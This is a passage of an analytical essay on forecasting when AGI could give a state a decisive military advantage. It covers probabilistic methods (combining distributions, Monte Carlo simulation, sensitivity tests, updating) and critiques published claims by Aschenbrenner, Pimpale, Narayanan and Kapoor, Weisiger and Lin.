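| **AGI after 2060 or never (20%)** | After 2060 or never: 4% | After 2060 or never: 8% | After 2060 or never: 4% | 4% |

Each cell gives the year of the military shift and the probability of that combination. If AGI arrives in 2028 and the lag is two years, the shift comes in 2030, and the probability of this combination is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the date and the lag are independent, so that learning when AGI arrived would not change the estimate of the lag.

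Adding up the cells dated 2035 or earlier gives 6 + 12 + 6 = 24 per cent. The same sum for other years gives the whole forecast:

| By the end of | AGI has arrived | The military balance has shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 6% |
| 2035 | 60% | 24% |
| 2038 | 60% | 36% |
| 2040 | 80% | 42% |
| 2044 | 80% | 52% |
| 2060 | 80% | 64% |

The remaining 36 per cent of cases involve no shift by 2060. In 16 per cent of all cases, AGI arrives by 2040 but doesn't produce a decisive advantage, and in the other 20 per cent it arrives after 2060 or never.

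### Why medians do not add

The median AGI date in this example is 2032 and the median lag is six years. Adding them gives 2038, but the chance of a shift by then is only 36 per cent, and the median date for the shift is 2044.

The whole gap here comes from the "never" outcomes. If the analyst counts only the cases in which the shift happens by 2060, the median is 2038 after all. But adding the medians ignores the chance that the shift doesn't happen by then. The AGI date and the lag each have a 20 per cent chance of ruling it out, and together they rule it out 36 per cent of the time.

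Medians can also mislead when every stage is certain to finish, because delays are usually skewed. A stage that should take a year can easily run three years over but can't finish three years early. Žliobaitė and Khokhlov studied the same problem in road traffic in *Optimal estimates for short horizon travel time prediction in urban areas* (2015). In their small example, the median times on three stretches of road add up to 20, but the median time for the whole trip is 24. For skewed delays like these, they expect the median of the total to lie between the sum of the medians and the sum of the averages.

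Adding the medians of successive stages can greatly underestimate the total time. For example, a military shift might require three stages in sequence, each with a 60 per cent chance of taking one year and a 40 per cent chance of taking four. The median for each stage is one year, so the medians add up to three years. But the chance that each of the three stages takes one year is only 22 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and the median total is six years. The means, 2.2 years per stage, add up to 6.6 years.

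In real data from St Petersburg, adding medians worked well for trips over a few stretches of road, and adding averages worked better for trips over about ten or more. A lag with six stages falls between the two, so calculating the whole distribution is safer.

Adding the most likely values causes a similar problem. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* gives the example of a programme to buy 32 drones. The most likely costs of the programme's parts add up to $2.47 billion, but it has only about a 15 per cent chance of costing that little. Its median cost is $2.61 billion.

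Very skewed stages also affect the pessimistic end of a forecast, because the largest item in a sum of heavy-tailed variables dominates the sum's high percentiles, according to *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (2012). A very long lag is therefore more likely to come from one badly delayed stage than from small delays in every stage. An analyst who wants a better estimate of the 90th percentile should study the stage with the longest tail, which for many end points will be doctrine or production.

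### A Monte Carlo recipe

Four dates and four lags fit in a table. With six stages, several takeoff speeds and a rival, there are too many combinations to list, so it is easier to sample them with a Monte Carlo simulation, like the one Sytsma ran for RAND. A spreadsheet is enough:

1. Draw an AGI date. If several forecasts of the same milestone disagree, first pick one at random, with better odds for the more credible ones. If AGI arrives after 2060 or never, record that and start the next run.
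2. Draw a takeoff speed, using the probabilities for that AGI date.
3. Draw any shared causes of delay, such as a reluctant legislature, and apply each one to every stage it would affect.
4. Draw whether each stage finishes at all and, if so, how long it takes at that takeoff speed.
5. Start each stage when the stages it depends on have finished, and note when the state has the forces it needs.
6. Do the same for the rival and its countermeasures. If the advantage doesn't last as long as the end point requires, record "no decisive advantage".
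7. Repeat 10,000 times. The chance of a shift by 2035 is the share of all runs in which it happens by then.

The last step has to include the runs that ended in "never". Leaving them out of the hand-worked example would raise the 2035 figure from 24 to 37.5 per cent.

The fifth step matters most when stages run in parallel, because the slowest one determines the finish date. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* explains that if two parallel tasks each have a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that both will is only 36 per cent. With three tasks, it is 22 per cent. These figures assume the tasks are independent. If the same budget dispute would delay both the factories and the training, they are more likely to be either both on time or both late.

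Shared causes are easier to estimate than a separate correlation for every pair of stages. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers* gives the example of labour productivity, which affects the cost of many parts of a programme. Where an analyst suspects a link between two stages but can't name the cause, GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements* recommends assuming a modest correlation rather than none, and cites a default of 0.3.

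With 10,000 runs, chance alone would rarely move a 24 per cent result by more than a percentage point. Errors in the inputs are a much bigger problem. GAO warns that the ranges experts give cover only 60 to 85 per cent of the possible outcomes, so an analyst should usually widen them.

The model may also leave something out. The AI Futures Project adjusted its results to allow for this. Its model gave a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. Brendan Halstead thought this too confident and used 60 and 80 per cent. He also gave a quarter of the runs a minimum takeoff length of six months, since the model might have missed some bottlenecks. A military forecast could similarly add a delay to some of its runs to allow for causes it doesn't list.

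Such simulations can rarely be checked against events. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes one that can, for a veterans' medical centre in Las Vegas with a deadline of August 2011. The simulation gave a median finish of March 2012. GAO was right that the deadline was unrealistic, but the department accepted the building in December 2011, between the 5th and 10th percentiles of the simulated finish dates. One building can't show whether the method is biased. GAO also points out that its results assume managers take no further steps to reduce the risks, whereas in a race for AGI both governments would be trying hard to change the result.

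### Separate results for each takeoff speed

The lag probabilities in the hand-worked example could be an average over three takeoff speeds. The probabilities below are also invented, but they average to exactly the original 20, 40, 20 and 20 per cent when weighted by the chance of each takeoff speed.

| Takeoff | Lag of 2, 6 or 12 years | No decisive advantage | Shift by 2030 | Shift by 2035 | Median |
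|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (30%) | 40%, 40%, 0% | 20% | 12% | 36% | 2042 |
| Intermediate (40%) | 20%, 40%, 20% | 20% | 6% | 24% | 2044 |
| Slow (30%) | 0%, 40%, 40% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 2046 |

A planner who saw only the overall 24 per cent would not know that a fast takeoff makes a shift by 2035 three times as likely as a slow one. The separate rows also make the forecast easier to revise, because evidence about takeoff may arrive years before any new weapon does.

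### If early AGI changes the lag

The calculations so far use the same lags whenever AGI arrives. The next table changes only the lags that follow AGI in 2028:

| Assumption about AGI in 2028 | Lag of 2, 6 or 12 years | Shift by 2030 | Shift by 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lags as for later AGI | 20%, 40%, 20% | 6% | 24% | 2044 |
| It finds forces unprepared | 10%, 30%, 40% | 3% | 18% | 2044 |
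| It brings a fast takeoff | 40%, 40%, 0% | 12% | 30% | 2044 |

The chance of no decisive advantage stays at 20 per cent in every row. The median doesn't move either, because all the lags that follow AGI in 2028 end by 2040. But the chance of a very early shift quadruples between the second row and the third. Similarly, when GAO added a strong correlation between related costs in its drone example, the median rose by only about $1 million, while the 80th percentile rose by $24 million. The correlation therefore matters much more to a planner who worries mainly about an early surprise than to one who only wants a central date.

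Forecasters disagree about whether early AGI would bring a faster or slower takeoff. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons to expect a faster one. First, AI can improve software faster than it can improve chips or build chip factories, and it will probably automate the software work first. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, AGI will arrive late and takeoff will also be slow.

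The simulations in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) show the same pattern. Among runs in which AI became a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 per cent had a stronger feedback loop than the group's earlier AI 2027 model, compared with 17 per cent of all runs. This is partly because the modellers chose to link the speed of progress in coding to the speed of progress in research judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, was not sure the pattern was right, because the world would have far more chips if AGI came late. The first methods to work would probably also waste computing power, leaving plenty of room for rapid improvement.

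The argument for the unprepared case is that governments will have adopted little AI, which Forethought expects if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. By 2035, governments would have had most of a decade to get used to AI.

Both effects are probably real, and which one is larger depends on the critical path. The fast-takeoff row seems to fit a cyber edge better, since that needs little equipment, while the unprepared row seems to fit superiority in a theatre that requires millions of drones. An analyst who weights the two rows equally gets 24 per cent, the same figure as if the date and the lag were independent, so the forecast should also give the range from 18 to 30 per cent.

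Only a strong correlation would matter this much. The 30 per cent figure uses the fast lags from the takeoff table, so it assumes that AGI in 2028 would certainly bring a fast takeoff. If the chance of a fast takeoff after AGI in 2028 rose from 30 to 40 per cent, and the chance of a slow one fell by the same amount, the 2035 figure would rise only from 24 to about 25 per cent.

The date of AGI also affects who leads. Forethought thinks the United States would very likely be the first to fully automate AI research if that happened by 2027, but that China would be about as likely to be ahead if it took until 2045. A forecast of American superiority should therefore assign a higher probability to "no decisive advantage" for the United States if AGI arrives late.

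A correlation of this kind doesn't show what a policy would achieve. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* distinguishes between asking what happens if an event occurs and asking what happens if someone chooses to cause it. In the first version of the example, a shift by 2035 has a 60 per cent chance if AGI arrives in 2028. But a government that diverted its drone budget to bring AGI forward to 2028 would have fewer drones when AGI arrived, and might face a longer lag. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around such choices, since decision-makers have often ignored forecasts that didn't show how their actions would affect the outcome. That means running the simulation once for each policy.

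### Sensitivity tests

A sensitivity test changes one assumption, keeps the others fixed and recalculates the result. When a test in the table changes the chance of no decisive advantage, the three lags split the remaining probability in the same proportions as before.

| Change to the hand-worked example | Shift by 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 2044 |
| AGI arrives four years later in each dated case | 6% | 2048 |
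| Every lag is two years longer | 6% | 2046 |
| No decisive advantage: 0% | 30% | 2040 |
| No decisive advantage: 40% | 18% | After 2060 or never |

The fall to 6 per cent is partly an artefact of the cut-off date. In the original example, three-quarters of the probability of a shift by 2035 falls in 2034, so adding two years to every lag pushes that portion past the cut-off. With these longer lags, the chance of a shift by 2037 is still 24 per cent. A simulation with smooth ranges would show a gentler decline. An analyst working by hand should check the years on either side of the cut-off.

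If the chance of no decisive advantage is 40 per cent, as in the last row, only 48 per cent of cases lead to a shift by 2060, so there is no median date before then. Disagreement about whether a decisive advantage is possible can therefore move the median more than disagreement about AGI dates.

Analysts should also test the structure of the model, for example by letting two stages overlap or adding a route to the end point that needs no new hardware. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project reported that improvements to its model had changed its views more than new evidence had. Changing one assumption about the shape of a trend moved Kokotajlo's model date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

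Analysts can also find the important assumptions by asking what the forecast would be if they knew one particular fact. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes an expert who first puts an event at 10 per cent. The expert then estimates how likely a related event is, and how likely the first event would be with and without it. Combining those answers gives 13 per cent. Molly considers the mismatch useful as evidence that thinking about the related event changed the expert's mind.

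In the hand-worked example, knowing that AGI had arrived in 2028 would raise the chance of a shift by 2035 from 24 to 60 per cent, and knowing that it hadn't would lower it to about 9. To find questions like this one, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters what would significantly change their views about AI risk, and produced 75 forecasting questions. Someone forecasting a military shift could ask weapons testers and factory managers what would change their views about that shift.

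### Updating when a stage finishes

When a stage finishes, the analyst replaces its range with the time it actually took and runs the simulation again.

The result may also change the estimates for later stages. In the missile example, state access takes six months and the whole lag is 5.5 years. If access instead takes a year because of an unusual contract dispute, the lag becomes six years. But if it takes a year because officials are slow to approve anything new, testing and approval may also take twice as long as estimated, which would make the lag seven years.

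Time that passes without a shift is also evidence. If AGI arrives in 2028 and there has been no shift by the end of 2030, the two-year lag is ruled out, and the probabilities of the other outcomes rise from 40, 20 and 20 per cent to 50, 25 and 25. The chance of a shift by 2034 falls from 60 per cent to 50, and the chance of no decisive advantage rises from 20 per cent to 25. Forecasters who only move the date back each time it passes miss the rise in the chance of no decisive advantage.

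New evidence should narrow a forecast on average, but it can sometimes widen it. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that signs of slower progress could make the project's forecasts less certain by spreading the probability over more years in the distant future.

GAO's *Updating and Documenting a Schedule Risk Analysis* advises repeating the analysis before major decisions and whenever unexpected problems appear. Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing specific triggers in advance, including AI that can complete several-week software projects without help and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind late AGI dates. The first review may be needed soon, because if METR's trend continues, AI will reach tasks of two working weeks, at a 50 per cent success rate, around spring 2027.

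### Reporting the result

A single date is not enough for a reader to use the forecast or check it later. The report should contain at least the following, here filled in with the invented figures:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| End point | The United States could break a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan within 60 days, within stated limits on losses, and could still do so two years later |
| Milestone | AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
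| Conditions | No major war before the milestone and no deliberate slowdown of AI |
| Percentiles | 10th: 2034. 25th: 2038. 50th: 2044. 75th and 90th: after 2060 or never |
| Chance of no shift by 2060 | 36%, including 16% in which AGI arrives by 2040 but gives no decisive advantage |
| Results by takeoff speed | Shift by 2035: 36% if fast, 24% if intermediate, 12% if slow |
| Assumption that matters most | For 2035, whether AGI arrives in 2028. For the median, the chance of no decisive advantage |
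| Next review | When state access is complete, or when AI can finish software projects lasting several weeks |

The percentiles in the table count the "never" cases.

Molly calls the most important assumption the "relevant dominant uncertainty", a term borrowed from Petersen and Smith's work on climate forecasts. It means the known gap in knowledge most likely to be preventing a better forecast. If that gap is whether submarines can stay hidden, a reader with access to secret sonar data may be able to improve the forecast immediately.

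These inputs are too rough to justify much precision, so outside a worked example, "about a one-in-four chance by 2035" is a fairer summary than "24 per cent".

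## Judging published claims about AGI and military advantage

Few published claims about AGI and military power include percentiles, or even a probability that the predicted shift never happens. Most are only a sentence or two in a longer argument, and the reader has to infer the assumptions. A reader can find most of the problems with these claims by asking six questions.

| Question | A typical mistake | Effect on the date |
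|---|---|---|
| Is the end point defined? | "Dominance" means winning a regional war on one page and disarming a nuclear power on another | Unclear |
| Does the milestone change midway? | The author dates AGI but describes what superintelligence could do | Too early |
| Which stages are missing? | A prototype goes straight into a war | Too early |
| Is the rival passive? | The rival never copies, counters or attacks | Too early, or too likely |
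| Is a lead in designs treated as a lead in forces? | Twenty years of extra research becomes an army twenty years ahead | Too early |
| Are old lags assumed fixed? | An average from programmes that people ran applies unchanged to programmes that AI helps run | Too late |

Four of these mistakes make the date too early and only one makes it too late, so a reader who works down the list will tend to favour long lags. A reader can correct for this by checking whether the author has also missed a quicker route, such as new software for existing weapons. It also helps to check the author's numbers against each other, because they aren't always consistent.

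### Aschenbrenner's one to three years

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published Situational Awareness, an essay in which he expected AGI around 2027. He claimed that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's edge over Iraq in the Gulf War. He thought a lead of "mere months" might be enough if there were a rapid intelligence explosion.

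He linked similar leads to very different outcomes. One was a victory like that in the 1991 Gulf War. He also thought superintelligence would probably let a state destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance". The Gulf War is evidence only about the first outcome.

Aschenbrenner's argument also shifts between two milestones, AGI and superintelligence. Most of it concerns superintelligence, but he warns that a country months behind on AGI could stay behind permanently. A reader who combines that warning with his 2027 date for AGI might expect a decisive advantage by 2028. If superintelligence took three years to follow AGI, the lead he mostly writes about would not begin until 2030.

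His figures for the lead and for the speed of research are only partly consistent. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which would make research more than ten times as fast as before. The table uses the earlier technology-gap formula to show how much faster research would have to be to open a gap of 20 or 30 years, his range for the Gulf War.

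| AI lead | Speed-up needed for a 20-year gap | Speed-up needed for a 30-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8 times | 11 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 16 times |
| 1 year | 21 times | 31 times |
| 7 months | 35 times | 52 times |
| 3 months | 81 times | 121 times |

A three-year lead fits his assumptions well. With a one-year lead, a tenfold speed-up in research would open a gap of only nine years, so the speed-up would have to be about twice as large.

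Recent leads have been shorter than a year. Govind Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months in 2026, and according to an article for the Modern War Institute, models that anyone can download trail the best ones by three months. Companies keep stronger models in-house, so the real leads may be longer. But turning a seven-month lead into a 20-year gap would require AI to speed up research 35-fold. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if less than 3 per cent of research time is spent on tests and other work that AI can't shorten.

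Aschenbrenner's claim about months depends less on this arithmetic. He suggests that the first superintelligences might shut down older militaries by hacking them, even before anyone had deployed them widely. Hacking needs no factories, so this claim skips fewer stages than the claim about years. It still leaves out gaining access and getting permission to attack, and he introduces it with "perhaps".

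He expected automated factories to supply millions of interceptors and billions of drones. But he also expected economic growth of tens of per cent a year, and an economy growing at 30 per cent a year only slightly more than doubles in three years. Converting factories would be faster, but making a billion drones a year would take more than 60 times the world's 2025 output. Arsenals of that size fit better with the "at most a decade" he allowed for the leader's economy to pull far ahead.

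The rival can also act to reduce the leader's advantage. Aschenbrenner expected China to steal American algorithms, wiping out most of the lead, unless AI companies greatly improved their security. In a footnote, he added that rivals would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters before it gained "a sufficient physical advantage". He therefore accepted that superintelligence would come before the physical advantage, but he didn't say how long before, and that interval is most of what a military forecast has to estimate.

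He also acknowledges "the many frictions that could slow things down", but argues that a decisive advantage wouldn't require anything godlike, since the coalition won with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. This is a good reply to someone who doubts that the necessary technology is possible, but it doesn't address how long a state would take to build it and train people to use it.

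The essay's record on other subjects is weak evidence about this claim. Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness*, a partly AI-written scorecard, graded three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. Their success matters here because it makes a long lead harder to keep. Some readers commenting on *How did Leo do?* (2026), another AI-assisted review, saw little evidence of an all-out Chinese push for AGI. Neither review could test what happens after superintelligence, because nobody has built it.

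Aschenbrenner's argument supports the narrower claim that a state reaching superintelligence two or three years before its rival could plausibly open a gap as large as the one in the Gulf War, but in weapon designs rather than fielded forces.

### Pimpale's two to five years

A counterforce strike aims to destroy a rival's weapons before the rival can use them. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), Pimpale estimates that the United States or China could become able to disarm a nuclear rival two to five years after gaining "a sufficient AI lead".

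He sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038 and states most of his assumptions:

- AI keeps improving at about its recent pace.
- It can do almost all routine office work and most programming, but it need not be superintelligent.
- Both countries already use it throughout their armed forces and defence industries, as far as they can.
- One of them is well ahead in AI.
- AI makes military hardware far cheaper to develop and produce.

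The weakest part of the estimate is its starting point, a lead of unspecified size. Pimpale leaves the size open because some of the technologies he considers would need a much larger lead than others. That makes sense for a survey of technologies, but it makes the estimate almost impossible to refute. If deterrence still held after five years, someone could always say the lead had been too small. A testable version would specify a lead, such as two years.

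The scenario's dates are also easy to misread as a forecast. If a state gained a sufficient lead in 2035, the estimate would put the threat to deterrence between 2037 and 2040. To forecast when deterrence would be threatened, an analyst would first have to estimate the chance that any state gains such a lead. In an earlier post, Pimpale argues that a slow takeoff makes a decisive advantage less likely because several projects would advance together. His scenario assumes fairly steady progress but still puts one country well ahead. He gives two plausible but uncertain reasons why that could happen: governments may clamp down on leaks between laboratories, and better AI may help the leader improve its AI faster.

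The low end of Pimpale's range, two years, looks too low given his own figures. He thinks the plan would depend on missile defence, which he expects to take three to five years to build. The plan could take two years in total only if construction starts before the lead is sufficient. If construction starts afterwards, and design and testing take even one year, the range becomes four to six years. He also notes that much of the knowledge needed for mass production is unwritten, so AI may not be able to supply it.

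In another respect his dates may be too late. He expected AI to complete tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s. By METR's measure, public models could complete tasks of 27 hours, more than three working days, by November 2026, though at a 50 per cent success rate. The AI in his scenario could therefore arrive well before 2032. Defence industries would then have had less time to adopt it, so the two to five years might lengthen even as the final date moved earlier.

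Pimpale takes the rival's response seriously and thinks early responses would work best. His estimate assumes that the leader, with better AI, could overcome new defences faster than the rival could create them. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, are more confident that deterrence would hold.

He also acknowledges that his analysis is qualitative, partly because much of the necessary information is secret, so "two to five years" is a judgement and not the output of a model. He leaves open whether AI can speed up the production of military hardware on the necessary scale, and whether a state could coordinate such an operation without leaks. He accepts that a reliable disarming strike may never become possible. Quoting the two to five years without that last point makes a much stronger claim than he did. In a forecast, his range belongs among the short lags, alongside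 a large probability of "never".

### Claims that change must be slow or small

The opposite mistake is to assume that AI will change armed forces as slowly as earlier technologies did, or that it can't change them much at all.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is probably the best-known case for slow change. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building applications and from people adopting those applications, and they expect large economic and social effects to take decades even if AI methods improve very quickly. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because engineers couldn't let unsafe cars learn on public roads. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

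This is good evidence against expecting every organisation to change as soon as AGI exists. However, the outcome it describes is civilian, and so are most of the obstacles. Regulators limit how fast a hospital or a car company can take risks, while a government at war can waive its own rules, as Ukraine did with drone testing. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject fast takeoffs and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, so an analyst who gives a fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance can't use their argument to estimate the lag in that case.

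The paper describes its view as a median outcome and gives no probabilities, so the claim that "militaries always take decades" goes well beyond it. That claim is also false, since both the LUCAS drone and Claude went from a contract to wartime use in less than a year. Decades is a more reasonable estimate for reorganising a whole force around a new way of fighting.

Slow adoption may be partly a choice. Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that institutions rather than technology hold back American military AI, and proposes five reforms that officials could make under their existing powers. If he is right, a frightened government could shorten some lags without waiting for better AI.

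Weisiger argues that AGI's military benefits would be real but limited. Germany's conquest of France in 1940, one of his examples, relied on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If they had realised sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. AGI might find the best available plan, but that plan would still be a gamble. He also expects early military AGI to have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

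Most of Weisiger's argument concerns an AGI that makes better or faster decisions in battle, and he says little about AGI that designs weapons or runs factories. His case against a disarming strike also depends on nuclear weapons remaining easier to hide than to find, which Pimpale thinks AI could change. His conclusion is therefore stronger for a war soon after AGI, when both sides would still have mostly familiar weapons, than for a war ten years later. Weisiger himself expects larger benefits in the longer term, especially for defenders.

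Mandle (2026) argues that drones and AI-assisted targeting have not fundamentally reshaped war, but that full autonomy might. A forecaster who cites only the first claim would be using the limits of today's AI to predict the effects of much more capable AI.

### Does the record of over-optimism apply to AI?

Defence organisations have often expected too much from new technology, which is a reason to distrust short lags. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) collects American examples. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of missile defence. The United States opened one operational site in 1975 and closed it within months. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun, then cancelled it in 2021, partly because the barrels wore out too quickly.

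Lin gives several explanations for excessive optimism about new military technology. Planners picture the best case and forget how similar projects overran. Programme managers need good news to protect their budgets, and military culture rewards a "can-do" attitude. He also describes the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that a new weapon will give a permanent advantage because the enemy won't respond. In 1971 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird called missiles with several independently aimed warheads the last frontier of America's nuclear advantage. The Soviet Union soon had its own, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Claims that the first state to build AGI will stay ahead for good deserve suspicion for the same reason.

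But Lin also cites Amara's law, the idea that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Many people doubted GPS in the 1970s, and at the start of the Gulf War a portable receiver still weighed eight kilograms. Nearly every American military vehicle and aircraft now relies on GPS. Amara's law is hard to use in a forecast, though, because the short run has no defined length.

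Lin's examples can't show how often optimists are wrong, since he chose them to illustrate a pattern and didn't count the successes. Most involve hardware, whose limits come from physics and manufacturing. Advocates of military AI say it is different because it mainly organises existing equipment better, much as the shipping container reorganised ports. Lin agrees that software is easier to change, but says military testing and secrecy rules still slow it down. The results so far are mixed. The Air Force uses AI to predict failures on more than 3,000 aircraft. But when the viewing angle changed, an experimental system for spotting missiles was right only about 25 per cent of the time, and it reported 90 per cent confidence in its wrong answers. Lin recommends judging military AI case by case.

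Lin's finding probably applies much more to the lag than to the date of AGI. The people who buy, sell and manage military AI have the same reasons to promise early delivery as those who promoted the electromagnetic gun, but most recent forecasts of AI capability have been too cautious. Advanced AI could help engineers find and fix its own faults, so its long-term effects might arrive sooner than those of GPS did.

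An auditor should ask where the estimate for each stage came from and what it measures. Lin suggests judging a technology over the whole period from the first commitment of resources to full operational capability, a stricter test than a demonstration or a first delivery. If a company promises a cyber tool in six months and similar tools have taken three years, six months belongs at the low end of the range for that stage. The company's optimism about the tool is not a reason to move the forecast date of AGI from 2032 to 2040.
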